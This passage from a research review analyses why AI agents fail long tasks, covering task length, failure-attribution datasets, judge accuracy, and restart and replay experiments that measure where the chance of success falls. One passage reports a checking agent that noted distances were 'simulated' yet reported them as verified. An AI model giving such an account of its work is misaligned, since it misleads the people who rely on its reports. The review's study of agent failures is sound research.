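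GPT-5.4 then explored each task's environment and scored the task on about 25 properties, including whether an agent can check its score with little effort and whether known methods are enough. Another property, whether the task divides into subtasks that each take a person less than 5% of the total time, is closely related to the question of hard steps.

Task properties other than length explained very little about failure. The three the analyst had picked in advance as most promising had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect ran opposite to the expected direction. In a wider set, only whether known methods are enough for the task had a significant effect in the expected direction, and it barely reached significance on one of three measures.

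Testing so many properties creates a serious risk of false positives. If none of 25 properties had any effect, about one would still pass a test at the 5% level. Fitting them all together would be worse, because 25 random properties would explain on average about a quarter of the variation across 100 tasks, and none of that fit would carry over to new tasks. The analyst reduced this risk by choosing the main properties in advance and correcting for the number of tests, but the correction makes real effects harder to detect.

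The result is weak evidence against task content as a predictor of failure, because errors in the recorded human times make the comparison less precise. GPT-5.4 also had to reduce most properties to yes or no without seeing a correct solution.

### When human time measures difficulty

Project Euler is a website of mathematical problems that people solve with insight and programming. Holmes and Schmitt compared human times on 50 of its problems with the results of 25 combinations of AI models and settings. They measured human time on each problem as the geometric mean of the five fastest solve times, counted from when the site published the problem.

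For 20 of the 25 combinations, the number of tokens per correct answer grew more slowly than human time. With GPT-5.4, a problem that took people ten times as long needed about 4.4 times as many tokens. This comparison covers only problems that a model solved in at least half of its attempts. Even among those, human time explained 54% of the variation in GPT-5.4's token use (on a logarithmic scale), so problems that take people equally long can differ greatly in how many tokens the model needs.

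The time problems take people predicted average success well. Holmes and Schmitt sorted the problems by this time, divided them into six groups and fitted an exponential curve to the groups' success rates, with a median $R^2$ of 0.92. But averaging within groups hides differences between problems that take people about equally long. The fit also left out any group in which a model solved nothing.

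As with Ord's fit to METR's data, the exponential shape doesn't show how the risk is spread over a task. Holmes and Schmitt point out that a Project Euler problem usually depends on finding one mathematical reduction, after which little can go wrong. People probably spend hours on such a problem because the reduction is hard to find. In that case, human time measures the difficulty of one step more than the number of steps.

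### Length within one kind of task

*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) provides evidence that length still matters among tasks of the same kind. It tests AI assistants that see through a simulated person's eyes and tell that person what to do. The 120 tasks fall into six categories. Claude Fable 5.1, the best model overall, succeeded in 85% of "decision" tasks, such as choosing the cheaper of two offers, but only 25% of "planning" tasks and 20% of "guidance" tasks, such as leading someone through a laboratory clean-up. With a perfect assistant, the same simulated person completed every task.

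Decision tasks often need only one judgment, while guidance and planning require the assistant to keep track of a changing scene, so the gap between categories reflects both length and content. To compare tasks within a category, the researchers measured length by the number of actions a perfect assistant would need. Success fell quickly as tasks got longer, especially in guidance and planning.

Length itself may not cause the failures. A clean-up with more bottles takes more actions, but it also has more labels to read and more safety rules to apply. Judging from the pass rates, each category has about 20 tasks, which is too few to separate these effects.

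The researchers also let three models write notes for later turns, which changed the memory demands without making the tasks shorter. Success rose by 5 to 15 points on tasks that involved finding lost objects or warning of things left open. Success on planning tasks fell by 5 points for two of the models. Five points is one task in a category of 20, so the gains only suggest that memory was a bottleneck.

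### Running out of steps

An agent may also fail a long task because it reaches its step limit. This seems to explain few of GPT-5.5's failures on *OSWORLD 2.0*, where it completed about 14% of tasks whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps.

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 tasks on the live web, such as planning a trip across several sites, with an average of 6.1 requirements per task. Claude Opus 4.6 met 68.9% of the requirements in an average task and all of them in 44.5% of tasks. If it had met each requirement independently with the same probability, it would have completed about 10% of tasks ($0.689^{6.1} \approx 0.10$), so the unmet requirements cluster in some tasks.

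Step limits could cause this clustering, because a run that stops early misses every later requirement. An early hard step or a task that is difficult throughout could also cause it. The benchmark's difficulty labels can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because Jang and colleagues assign them by the number of planned steps and websites. Measuring the limit's effect requires raising it and seeing how many more runs succeed.

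### Crossing length with difficulty

A better test would vary length and difficulty separately. Researchers could create an easy and a hard version of one critical step, such as fixing an obvious bug and fixing a subtle one, and place each after a short and a long stretch of routine work. The experiments with long runs of trivial steps vary only the amount of routine work.

The table gives the success rates that the product rule predicts if the agent gets each routine step right 99.9% of the time.

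| Critical step | After 20 routine steps | After 200 routine steps |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (95% success) | 93% | 78% |
| Hard (50% success) | 49% | 41% |

The extra routine work lowers both success rates by the same proportion, about a sixth. If the other three results matched the table but the agent completed far fewer than 41% of the long tasks with the hard step, the likely reason would be that the long history made the hard step harder.

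The comparison is fair only if the agent reaches the critical step with the same files, tools and information in the short and long versions of the task. Both versions must have the same kind of routine steps and give the agent the same chances to notice and repair errors in them. The agent's budget must grow with the task, so that it has as many spare steps in the long version as in the short one. The grader must apply the same standard to the critical step in both versions.

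Chung and colleagues' web tasks come closest to this design, but their first two distractors make the solution longer as well as harder. Adding routine page visits to the tasks with fewer distractors would equalise the lengths.

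## Traces in which people or models marked the first mistake

In failure attribution, a person or a language model reads the trace (the record) of a failed run and marks the step that caused the failure. If a few hard steps caused most failures, the marks from many runs of one task should fall at the same points in the task.

### What makes an error decisive

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs. In each run, a team of language-model agents with different roles tried to answer a question, usually by searching the web. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 runs. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs four others.

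Three experts marked the decisive error in these runs, which Zhang and colleagues define by a thought experiment. Take a failed run $\tau$ with a mistake at step $t$. Replace that action with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone, and adjust the later actions so that they are correct too. Call the result $\tau^{(t)}$, and let $Z$ be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. The mistake is decisive if the change turns failure into success, and the label goes to the earliest such mistake:

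$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\} .$$

Taken literally, this definition can count a harmless mistake as decisive. Suppose an agent harmlessly miscounts search results at step 3, then misreads the crucial table at step 10. Correcting step 3 and everything after it also corrects step 10, so the miscount meets the definition. In practice, the expert annotators had to judge which mistakes were severe, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this can be subjective. The annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They spent 84 hours on the 184 runs, about 27 minutes on each.

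The annotators also only imagined the corrections and assumed the agents would make no further errors. In restart experiments, the same agent continues, making errors at its usual rate.

### How often models find the marked step

Reading traces takes a long time, so researchers would like models to do it. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues asked a model to find the error by reading the whole trace at once, by reading it one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing the half that contained the error. The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%. On the hand-crafted system, the best step accuracy was 8.77%.

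Newer methods find the marked step more often. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a model looks for steps that conflict with a specific piece of evidence, such as an instruction or an earlier tool result. It then sets aside errors that the agent repaired or that had no effect, and picks one of those that remain. This method found the marked step in 13 of the 58 hand-crafted runs (22.4%), while Claude Opus 4.6 with a simple prompt found it in 16. Over seven test sets, though, TRAJDEBUG averaged 34.1%, compared with 31.3% for the best model with a simple prompt.

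Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, have a model map which earlier results each step used, then trace suspicious steps forwards and backwards along those links. Their method found the exact step in up to 52.7% of all 184 runs. That figure isn't comparable with the 8.77% figure because it also includes the algorithm-generated runs, which average about 9 steps, compared with about 52 for the hand-crafted ones.

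Papers can report very different scores for the same model on the same runs. Given the whole trace at once, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the exact labeled step in about 35% of the 184 runs in Qi and colleagues' test, but in only 14.7% in Deng and colleagues' test. It came within one step of the label 46% of the time in Deng and colleagues' test, so much of the gap may come from small differences in how the prompts define or number a step.

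Accuracy is far higher when researchers have planted the error. On 300 such runs, Deng and colleagues' method reached 80.3%, and simply showing a model the whole trace gave about 70%. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. The cause of failure is also known when the error is planted, whereas a natural failure may have several causes or none that a reader can identify. Some of the low scores on natural failures may therefore reflect doubtful labels.

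It is also unclear how much the exact step matters for repairing a failure. Qi and colleagues had the model GLM-5.1 attempt 100 bug-fixing tasks, then retry the 28 it failed with advice based on each failed run. It solved 9 of the 28 with TRAJDEBUG's diagnosis, 8 with a diagnosis from a simple prompt and 6 after general reflection on the run. The comparison doesn't include a retry without advice, which would probably also have solved some.

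### Labels for every step

Who&When marks one step per run. For most runs, Rahman and colleagues used labels for every step, so they could study how errors follow one another. They studied 2,518 runs: 1,851 on command-line tasks (which they call "computer use"), 565 in software engineering, and 102 in bioinformatics, where annotators marked only the first mistake.

A step counts as an error under their rule if it meets three conditions. It must be a decision that changes something, so reading a file can't be an error. It must be wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. And it must lead away from any path that could still solve the task. The last condition can't be meant literally, because 343 of the runs contained a marked mistake and still succeeded.

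Two annotators independently marked the first mistake, and a third settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for which step contained the first one.

After a first mistake, software-engineering agents recovered in 72% of runs and computer-use agents in 19%. The overall rate of 30.5% is closer to the lower figure because computer use supplied about three quarters of the runs with a mistake. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to feedback, since software-engineering agents can run tests that expose a bad edit and confirm its repair. Differences in task difficulty could also contribute.

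Agents recovered about as often whether or not they noticed the mistake. In software engineering, they recovered 76% of the time both when a model that read the trace found signs that they had noticed and when it found none. In computer use, they recovered 18% of the time when they had noticed and 16% when they had not.

A model also classified 6,967 mistakes as either root errors, which are new, or consequences of earlier mistakes. Invalid commands and other faulty actions were the most common kind of mistake, but only 35% of them were root errors, compared with 69% of reasoning errors. The share of root errors fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. This fits the cascade account, although two models from the same family agreed only moderately on the classification (kappa 0.64).

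But about 45% of all the mistakes were root errors, or roughly three per run with any mistake. This is evidence against the idea that a failed run contains a single root error and the mistakes it caused.

In 588 runs, or 43% of all failures, the annotators found no first mistake. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as diffuse, building up gradually through weak decisions. That is possible, but these runs don't show that failure was spread over many steps. Under their rule, a choice that was reasonable at the time doesn't count as a mistake, so a run may have gone wrong at one step through a sensible guess that turned out to be false. Or the agent may never have opened the file it needed, which the rule can miss because no single step is wrong.

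### Judges and the Scout verifier

Rahman and colleagues selected 1,423 of the runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE and asked six models to find the first mistake. The best model found the exact step in 26.8% of failed software-engineering runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. Counting answers within three steps as correct raised the best results to 49% and 54%.

In software engineering and computer use, the best judges scored only slightly higher than a judge that called every run a failure would. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of failures a judge catches with the share of its failure verdicts that are correct, were 69.9% and 88.2%. Because 51% of the benchmark's software-engineering runs and 75% of its computer-use runs are failures, calling every run a failure would score about 68% and 86%. These results hardly support the paper's view that deciding whether a run failed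 is much easier than finding where.

They then trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labelled runs. Given several finished runs of each task, Scout picks the one it rates most likely to be correct. This selection raised the share of tasks solved from 81.8% for a single run to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash selecting instead, the shares were 80.9% and 77.4%.

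These gains show that training on step labels can produce a useful judge of whole runs, but they don't measure how well Scout locates mistakes, because choosing between finished runs only requires recognising which succeeded.

### What clustered errors imply about hard steps

In these labeled traces, wrong steps tend to follow wrong steps. In software engineering, the error rate is 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. Rahman and colleagues take this as evidence that a mistake causes more mistakes later in the run. Sinha and colleagues showed that this can happen, at least in simple tasks, by planting errors. In traces without planted errors, however, the same pattern can have other causes.

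Differences between tasks are enough to explain why errors are more common after other errors. Suppose an agent gets half of its steps wrong on tasks that contain 8% of all steps, gets 1% wrong on all other tasks, and no error affects any other. A step would then be wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 41% of the time after a wrong one, almost exactly the software-engineering figures.

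The share of runs with no marked mistake gives a rough way to compare the two explanations. If the software-engineering rates came only from errors causing errors, about 43% of 28-step runs would have no mistakes. With the mixture of tasks just described, 69% would. The actual share was 54%. Real runs vary in length, which raises both predictions, so the data slightly favour errors causing errors. This evidence is weak because a different mixture of tasks could match all three numbers.

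A single hard step can also produce a cluster of mistakes. If an agent can't install a program and tries the same failing command ten times, the trace contains ten wrong steps in a row caused by one obstacle. Repeated actions were among the most common mistakes in Rahman and colleagues' classification.

Clustering is therefore compatible with all three accounts. It shows that errors are not both independent and equally likely at every step, so one can't estimate a run's chance of success by multiplying an average accuracy per step. It doesn't show whether the first error in a cluster was a slip or the result of a hard step. To tell, one would need to know what happens when the same agent reaches the same point again.

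### Coding agents that go wrong early

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) provide another large set of labels for coding agents in *Failure as a Process*. (This is not the Zhao who studied hazards within tasks.) They analysed 1,794 runs of 89 command-line tasks, using seven models in three scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked each failed run and settled the final version. The annotators agreed well, with kappas between 0.78 and 0.94, though starting from the same draft probably raised their agreement.

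Each of the 1,184 failed runs was marked with its decisive error and a later "lock-in" step, after which the agent never got back on course. The median run was 27 steps long, and the median decisive error came at step 7. Lock-in followed a median of one step later. The first visible sign of trouble typically appeared around step 16.

In one run, GPT-5 tried to change into a code repository at step 2, but the command failed without an error message. The agent assumed it was in the right folder and built an entire website in the wrong one. It discovered the mistake only at step 23, when an error from the version-control program Git showed that the folder was not a repository. Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at step 6, but they acknowledge that this means only that the agent did not recover. Recovery was presumably still possible at step 23, because the agent could have moved the files.

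Of the 610 successful runs, 71% contained at least one error that the agent recovered from. Under Rahman and colleagues' stricter rule, only about 30% of solved runs contained a mistake.

Zhao and colleagues also classified the causes of the decisive errors. In 57.9% of failed runs, the agent had access to the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. The most common of these errors was acting on an unchecked assumption, which accounted for 30.7% of all failures. In another 32.8% of failed runs, the agent lacked the knowledge or skill for the step. The remaining 9.4% failed mostly because of obstacles in the environment.

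A missing piece of knowledge is probably a hard step, since it would stop the same agent every time. An unchecked assumption could be either a slip or a hard step, because an agent might make it once in twenty runs or in all of them. The data can't show how often an agent would repeat its error, since they include at most one run per task from each combination of model and scaffold.

### Evidence that agents ignored

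Wang and colleagues looked further back than the decisive step. They used Claude to mark the earliest fault that led to the failure in each of 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. No person checked a sample of Claude's annotations. The closest thing to a check is a comparison with the human labels for the Who&When runs. Claude's mark was within one step of the human label in 59% of those runs. It was earlier in 37 runs, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the false belief that the agent later acted on.

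The median fault occurred 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on the contradiction. In one case, an agent responsible for checking results noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported them as verified. Agents sometimes detected trouble and made a new plan, but they typically changed the next action without correcting the false belief, and no response fully removed the error.

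This helps explain how one early error can spoil a long run, but it doesn't show that the agents could easily have used the evidence. A model reading the finished trace searches for contradictions in a run already known to have failed, while the agents had to pick out the important line among many others. The study didn't include successful runs, which may contain just as much ignored evidence of other errors.

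Using a text search rather than anyone's judgment, Wang and colleagues also found that 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs in Who&When (45%) ended when the model provider's content filter rejected a request and the orchestrator crashed. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then submitted a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25. An agent may well have made a serious mistake before the crash, but nobody can know whether it would have recovered. Accuracy on the hand-crafted runs therefore partly measures how well a method reproduces the annotators' labels for these runs.

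### Early errors without a hard early step

The typical position of the marked step varies widely between studies, partly because their marking rules and tasks differ. The table gives medians, except for Qi and colleagues, who report only the general pattern.

| Runs | Failed runs | Share with a marked step | Position of that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, software engineering | about 140 | 50% | step 14, in runs of 23 |
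| Rahman and colleagues, computer use | about 1,170 | 57% | step 7, in runs of 24 |
| Zhao and colleagues, command line | 1,184 | 100% | step 7, in runs of 27 |
| Wang and colleagues, mostly web questions | 95 | 100% | 18% of the way through |
| Qi and colleagues, software engineering | 110 | 78% | middle to late |

The median first mistake can come early even if early steps are no harder than later ones. If the chance of a first mistake were 5.3% at every step, the rate measured after correct steps in computer use, the median in 24-step runs that contain a mistake would be about step 8, close to the observed 7. In software engineering, a constant 3.0% chance would put the median at about step 10, but the observed median is 14. Coding agents begin by reading code, which can't count as an error under Rahman and colleagues' rule.

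The relative position of an error also depends on how long the agent continues afterwards. If an agent makes an error at step 10 and stops at step 20, the error falls halfway through the run. If it instead continues to step 50 trying to repair the damage, the same error falls a fifth of the way through. Zhao and colleagues found that agents that kept trying to repair the wrong problem continued for a median of 21 steps after lock-in.

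### A rule that requires one step will find one

When a labeling rule guarantees exactly one critical step per failed run, finding one in each run isn't evidence that failure is concentrated in a few hard steps. Agent A from the first section has 100 equally risky steps and never recovers from a slip. Correcting the first slip and everything after it would save any of its failed runs, so annotators would mark one critical step in each. They would also mark one in each of agent B's failed runs, although nearly all of B's failures come from the same hard step.

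For their own benchmark of failed runs, Qi and colleagues told annotators to choose the earliest mistake when several were responsible for a failure. In a sample of 50 failed runs from existing benchmarks, people found an average of 7.6 errors per run, one of which was already labeled critical. Agents had repaired 62% of the others, and 7% had no effect. The remaining 31%, about two per run, lasted until the end. Some of those were probably consequences of the critical error, but one label per run isn't enough to tell them from independent causes. In Wang and colleagues' runs, a second, independent fault contributed to 34 of the 95 failures.

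Discarding disputed cases makes the labels look even more consistent. Qi and colleagues had three people annotate 110 failed coding runs. In 24 of them, no two annotators chose the same step. The released benchmark leaves those runs out, and the reported kappa of 0.67 covers only the remaining 86, which average about 120 steps.

The strongest sign that the annotation rule affects the results comes from comparing Rahman and colleagues' findings with Zhao and colleagues'. Both studied command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, with several of the same models and two of the same scaffolds. Annotators marked no step as wrong in 43% of failed runs when they were allowed to, but found an error in every run when they had to identify the one that determined the outcome.

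Hindsight probably also makes one step stand out. Zhao and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge, from only the first part of a run, whether the run was already past lock-in. The model flagged fewer than one in ten failures before that point. The errors may have been hard to see at the time, or they may have become decisive only because of what happened later in the run.

Single-step labels are still useful for debugging, and they show that agents often keep acting on an early false belief, but they can't show whether different runs of a task fail at the same place. To test that, researchers could collect several dozen failed runs of one task by the same agent and have annotators mark every error that the agent didn't repair, with the option of marking none. Step numbers can't be used to compare the runs, because the agent may open the right file at step 4 in one run and at step 15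 in the next, so the annotators would have to assign each error to a part of the task from a list fixed in advance. If failures came from equally likely slips, the errors would be spread across the list roughly in proportion to the work in each part, whereas a hard step would put most of them under one entry.

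## Restarting agents mid-run to measure where the chance of success falls

Shen and colleagues restart a coding agent from intermediate states of its own failed runs to measure how those runs would otherwise have gone. An annotator who marks the step that ruined a run can only guess at this.

### How to measure a prefix value

To rebuild a state, the researchers start a fresh copy of the task's software environment and rerun the agent's recorded commands in order. After each command, they compare the output and the changed files with the record, ignoring details such as timestamps and temporary file names. If anything else differs, they drop the run. This happened with about a quarter of the runs, usually because a command had printed random values.

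The agent then receives the messages it had seen up to that point and continues with a new random seed and the steps left from its 100-step limit. The benchmark's tests check whether each continuation solves the task. The share that succeeds estimates the prefix value $V(h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history after $t$ steps. Repeating this along the whole run gives a curve that starts at the task's ordinary success rate and ends at zero, because the run failed.

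Testing every step would take too many runs, so Shen and colleagues first run eight continuations from every fifth step, and from every tenth after step 50. Where the success rate drops by at least 25 percentage points between two neighbouring tested steps, they test the steps in between to locate the drop more precisely. They then increase the sample to 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop. Measuring one success-rate curve for the first agent took 331 continuations on average.

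The two agents used the same simple scaffold, one with Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-27B and the other with Qwen3.5-9B. Each attempted 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified eight times. The 27B agent succeeded in 68% of runs and the 9B agent in 34%. The curves cover 47 failed runs of the 27B agent and 60 of the 9B agent, all on tasks that the same agent had solved in two to six of its eight attempts.

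### Drops, cliffs and erosion

The drop at step $t$ is the loss of prefix value there:

$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t) .$$

Dividing a drop by the starting value $V(h_0)$ gives the step's share of the loss, and in a failed run the shares add up to 100%. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop. The point of no return is the earliest step from which the value stays below 15%, with 95% confidence at each point tested. The concentration $C$ compares the largest drop with the sum of all the drops, leaving out any rises:

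$$C = \frac{\max_t \Delta_t^+}{\sum_t \Delta_t^+}, \qquad \Delta_t^+ = \max(\Delta_t, 0) .$$

Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if $C$ is at least 0.5 and erosion if it is lower.

Suppose an agent takes five steps to fix a bug. It reproduces the fault, reads a class, decides the fault is in a different class, edits that class and submits. The table gives two possible sets of values for such a run.

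| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run: prefix value | 60% | 60% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| First run: drop in points | | 0 | 10 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Second run: prefix value | 60% | 52% | 35% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Second run: drop in points | | 8 | 17 | 15 | 10 | 10 |

In the first run, step 3 accounts for 40 of the 60 points lost, so $C$ is 0.67 and the failure is a cliff. Step 3 is both the decisive step and the point of no return. In the second run, step 2 accounts for 17 of the 60 points lost, so $C$ is 0.28 and the failure is erosion. Step 2 is decisive by only two points, and the point of no return comes at step 4.

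Noise in the estimates creates false drops, which would make every failure look like erosion, so Shen and colleagues calculate $C$ from the curve that best fits the estimates without ever rising.

### A decisive step need not be a hard step

Suppose that at some step the agent takes a good action with probability $p$, after which its chance of success is $G$. Otherwise it takes a bad action, after which its chance is $W$. The value before the step is $pG + (1-p)W$, so a bad action causes a drop of

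$$pG + (1-p)W - W = p\,(G - W) .$$

The less likely the agent was to get the step right, the less its chance of success falls when it gets the step wrong. The table assumes that $G$ is 80% and $W$ is zero.

| Chance of a good action | Value before the step | Drop after a bad action | Rise after a good action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 79% | 79 points | 1 point |
| 50% | 40% | 40 points | 40 points |
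| 10% | 8% | 8 points | 72 points |
| 0% | 0% | none | never occurs |

So a slip causes the largest drop in the chance of success. A step the agent can never do causes no drop, because the chance was already zero before the agent reached it. Very hard steps are easier to see in runs that get past them, because the chance of success rises afterward. But Shen and colleagues built curves only for failed runs, and their fitting method flattens any rise.

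A cliff therefore doesn't show whether a failed run came from agent A, which fails through slips, or agent B, which has one hard step. Neither agent recovers from errors, so every failed run of either is a cliff with $C = 1$. Erosion is more informative because it requires a run to lose its chance of success in several stages, which can't happen with either agent.

### The shapes of 107 failures

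| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 47 | 60 |
| Cliffs | 17 | 20 |
| Erosion | 30 | 40 |
| Cliffs among runs that ended before step 100 | 12 of 29 | 12 of 16 |
| Cliffs among runs that used all 100 steps | 5 of 18 | 8 of 44 |
| Median position of the decisive step | 28% of the run | 27% of the run |
| Median gap from decisive step to point of no return | 6 steps | 19 steps |

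For both agents, nearly two thirds of the failures were erosion. This is the most direct measurement of how failure is spread over a run, and it counts against the idea that a single fatal error, whether a slip or a failure at a hard step, decides most failed runs.

The method probably misses some cliffs. On simulated curves, it correctly classified 79% of one kind of cliff and 97% of another, and misclassified 1% of erosions as cliffs. If the error rates were the same on real runs, the first agent would have about 17 to 21 cliffs and the second about 20 to 25, so erosion would still be more common.

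The step limit matters more. As a run approaches step 100, the agent has fewer steps left to finish, so its chance of success can fall even if it makes no mistake. Of the runs that ended earlier, 24 of 45 were cliffs, compared with 13 of the 62 that used every step. Shen and colleagues repeated the first round of tests on ten runs of each agent, this time giving every continuation a full 100 steps. The decisive step moved later in four of the first agent's runs and in all ten of the second's. Much of the second agent's erosion may therefore come from working slowly.

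A cliff can also be very small, because $C$ is the largest drop as a proportion of the fitted curve's starting value. The median drop across the first agent's 17 cliffs is about 27 points, but four of the drops are six points or less, which is too small to tell from noise.

Nine of the second agent's cliffs came at the last step. The fitted chance of success just before that step was between 41% and 91%, but the agent's final action in the recorded run led to failure. Most of these look like slips, because the same agent usually succeeded from the same state.

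Erosion, however, can start from one wrong idea. In a run on SymPy, a mathematics library, the agent had a 75% chance of success at step 5. At step 7, it decided that a function called `cancel()` was introducing invalid values. It pursued that idea, and by step 28 its chance of success had fallen to almost zero. This looks more like a cascade from one error than a series of unrelated slips.

The study includes up to three failed runs per task, but Shen and colleagues don't report whether runs of the same task went wrong at the same part of the work, as we would expect if a hard step caused the failures. On one Django task, the decisive step was step 11 in two runs and step 95 in a third. The first two runs may have failed at the same hard step, or the match may be a coincidence.

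### Measured drops and marked mistakes

The decisive action often looks harmless. In a run on the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent had confirmed a bug in subfigure spacing and read the right class at step 5. At step 6 it ran a file search because it now thought a different class handled the spacing. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations started just before that search and in none started just after it. Three of four judge models placed the first mistake at step 17, where the agent stated its wrong diagnosis, and the fourth placed it at step 49, a passing test.

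The judges often marked steps other than the decisive one. Shen and colleagues gave the judges, all OpenAI models, the first agent's 47 failed runs and Rahman and colleagues' definition of an error. The judges marked 162 steps. Seven were on the decisive step or within the short interval to which the researchers had narrowed it, 67 came before it, 45 came between it and the point of no return, and 43 came after that point. The researchers also restarted the agent at least 16 times from before and at least 16 times from after each of 95 marked steps, and at 64 of them (67%) the success rate did not drop. A human annotator did only slightly better, with 2 of 23 marks on the decisive step or interval and no drop at 5 of the 10 marked steps tested.

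Shen and colleagues conclude that labels don't show where a task was lost. Their data support this, but the labels aren't as bad as the figure of 7 in 162 suggests. The decisive step is itself uncertain, since the researchers' procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time when they simulated it on the measured curves, and came within three steps 47% of the time. The tests at marked steps are noisy too. If the true success rate fell from 35% to 25%, two samples of 16 would show no drop about a third of the time. The two best judges' marks also captured 16% of the total loss within one step on either side, four times as much as a randomly chosen step.

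A step marked as an error can also be a real error when the chance of success doesn't drop there. If an agent that has adopted a wrong diagnosis always goes on to write the wrong fix, the fix is a real error, but it doesn't lower the agent's chance of success, which was already gone after the diagnosis. A reviewer who caught the wrong fix could still save the run, because the point of no return applies only when the same agent continues alone.

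### What a restart gains

The measured values can be used to decide when to abandon a run and start over. Shen and colleagues define the restart point as the first step at which a fresh run, limited to the remaining steps, would have a chance of success at least 10 percentage points higher than continuing. From their recorded runs, they calculate that restarting there would raise the success rate on the first agent's tasks from 44% to 57%, assuming the software never restarts a run that was going to succeed. Restarting where a judge marks a mistake would instead lower the success rate by 3 to 8 points. The judges often mark the mistake too late in failed runs, and the two newest judges also marked one in eight of ten successful runs.

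The researchers then carried out real restarts for the 30 failed runs that had a restart point, with eight fresh attempts each. These succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. In 13 of the 30 runs, however, the restart point was step 0, where restarting and continuing are the same thing. It appeared there only because two estimates of the same success rate happened to differ. Separating the published results gives a clearer picture:

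| Restart point | Runs | Continuing | Fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 13 | 27% | 26% |
| Later | 17 | 25% | 49% |

Starting over nearly doubled the agent's chance of success where it had begun to go wrong. The true gain is probably somewhat smaller, because the rule picks points where the estimated chance of success from continuing is low, and some of those estimates are low only because of random error.

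Going back only a few steps may not be enough. Wang and colleagues conclude that restoring a recent checkpoint would help with few of the failures they studied, because the faults usually entered early. A controller would also need a signal that takes much less compute, since it can't sample hundreds of continuations to decide whether to rescue one run.

### The failures without a curve

The first agent failed 380 of its 1,200 runs. Only 84 of those failures (22%) came from the 21 tasks it solved two to six times, the only tasks with curves. Another 224 (59%) came from the 28 tasks it never solved, and the remaining 72 came from 24 tasks it solved once or seven times. For the second agent, 66% of failures came from tasks it never solved.

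On a task the agent never solves, the prefix value is close to zero from the start, so there is no drop to find. Yet these are the tasks most likely to contain steps the agent can't do. The counts of cliffs and erosions therefore cover only about a fifth of each agent's failures and don't measure how common hard steps are overall. They also come from two models of the same family on one benchmark.

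A rebuilt state may differ from the original in ways that are hard to see. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored snapshots of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random and a fixed rule, rather than a model, chose the actions. Restored copies of the same snapshot behaved identically in all 24 states tested, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when the failure rate was 20%. The snapshots did not save the random-number generator's position, and restoring it removed every difference.

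This problem is probably less serious for prefix values, because they are averages over random continuations. The rebuilt runs can differ from the original as long as they succeed as often as it would have. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test, the final result never changed. Shen and colleagues found that continuations from the start of five runs succeeded at the agent's ordinary rate, within sampling error, but they had no comparable check for later steps.

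### Replacing one action

If an agent fails a task because of a single hard step, correcting that step should rescue the run, even when the agent always fails on its own. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested this on simulated office work for an online shop, such as refunds and product recalls. They selected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, on tasks that the agent had failed in at least two of three fresh attempts. When they restarted these runs without changing anything, the agent succeeded only 3.5% of the time.

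Another model then read each failed run and replaced one action, and the original agent continued from there five times. For comparison, the researchers also replayed the agent's own action at the same step and let the agent continue five times. The difference between the two success rates is the effect of the repair. Grok 4.7, the best of the 13 models, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points on average. Only five of the 62 failures could not be repaired by any of the models.

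This is good evidence for hard steps, since one correct action was often enough for the agent to succeed in runs it otherwise almost always failed. It also covers the kind of failure that prefix-value curves miss. But Canale and Soulis designed the tasks around traps, such as a memo with an unremarkable title that changes the promised delivery dates. They also excluded runs that had reached the step limit, which one action is unlikely to repair. Both choices make it more likely that one action will repair a run than it would be in ordinary work.

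Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had earlier tried a similar approach in *DoVer*, using teams of agents that mostly answered questions by searching the web. They split each failed run into "trials", which each began with a new plan. For every trial, a model guessed what had gone wrong and edited the plan or an instruction at that point, and the team continued from there three separate times. The continuations succeeded 17.6% of the time on the tasks from Who&When, 27.5% on easier web questions and 49% on maths problems.

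These percentages overstate the effect of the edits if some runs would have succeeded on a second try anyway. The reported comparisons don't include runs continued from the same point without an edit. Canale and Soulis later added that comparison.

Ma and colleagues also found that any one of several different edits could make the same failed run succeed. The web runs averaged between 2.5 and 4 trials, and each trial could fail for its own reason, so a run may not have a single decisive step.

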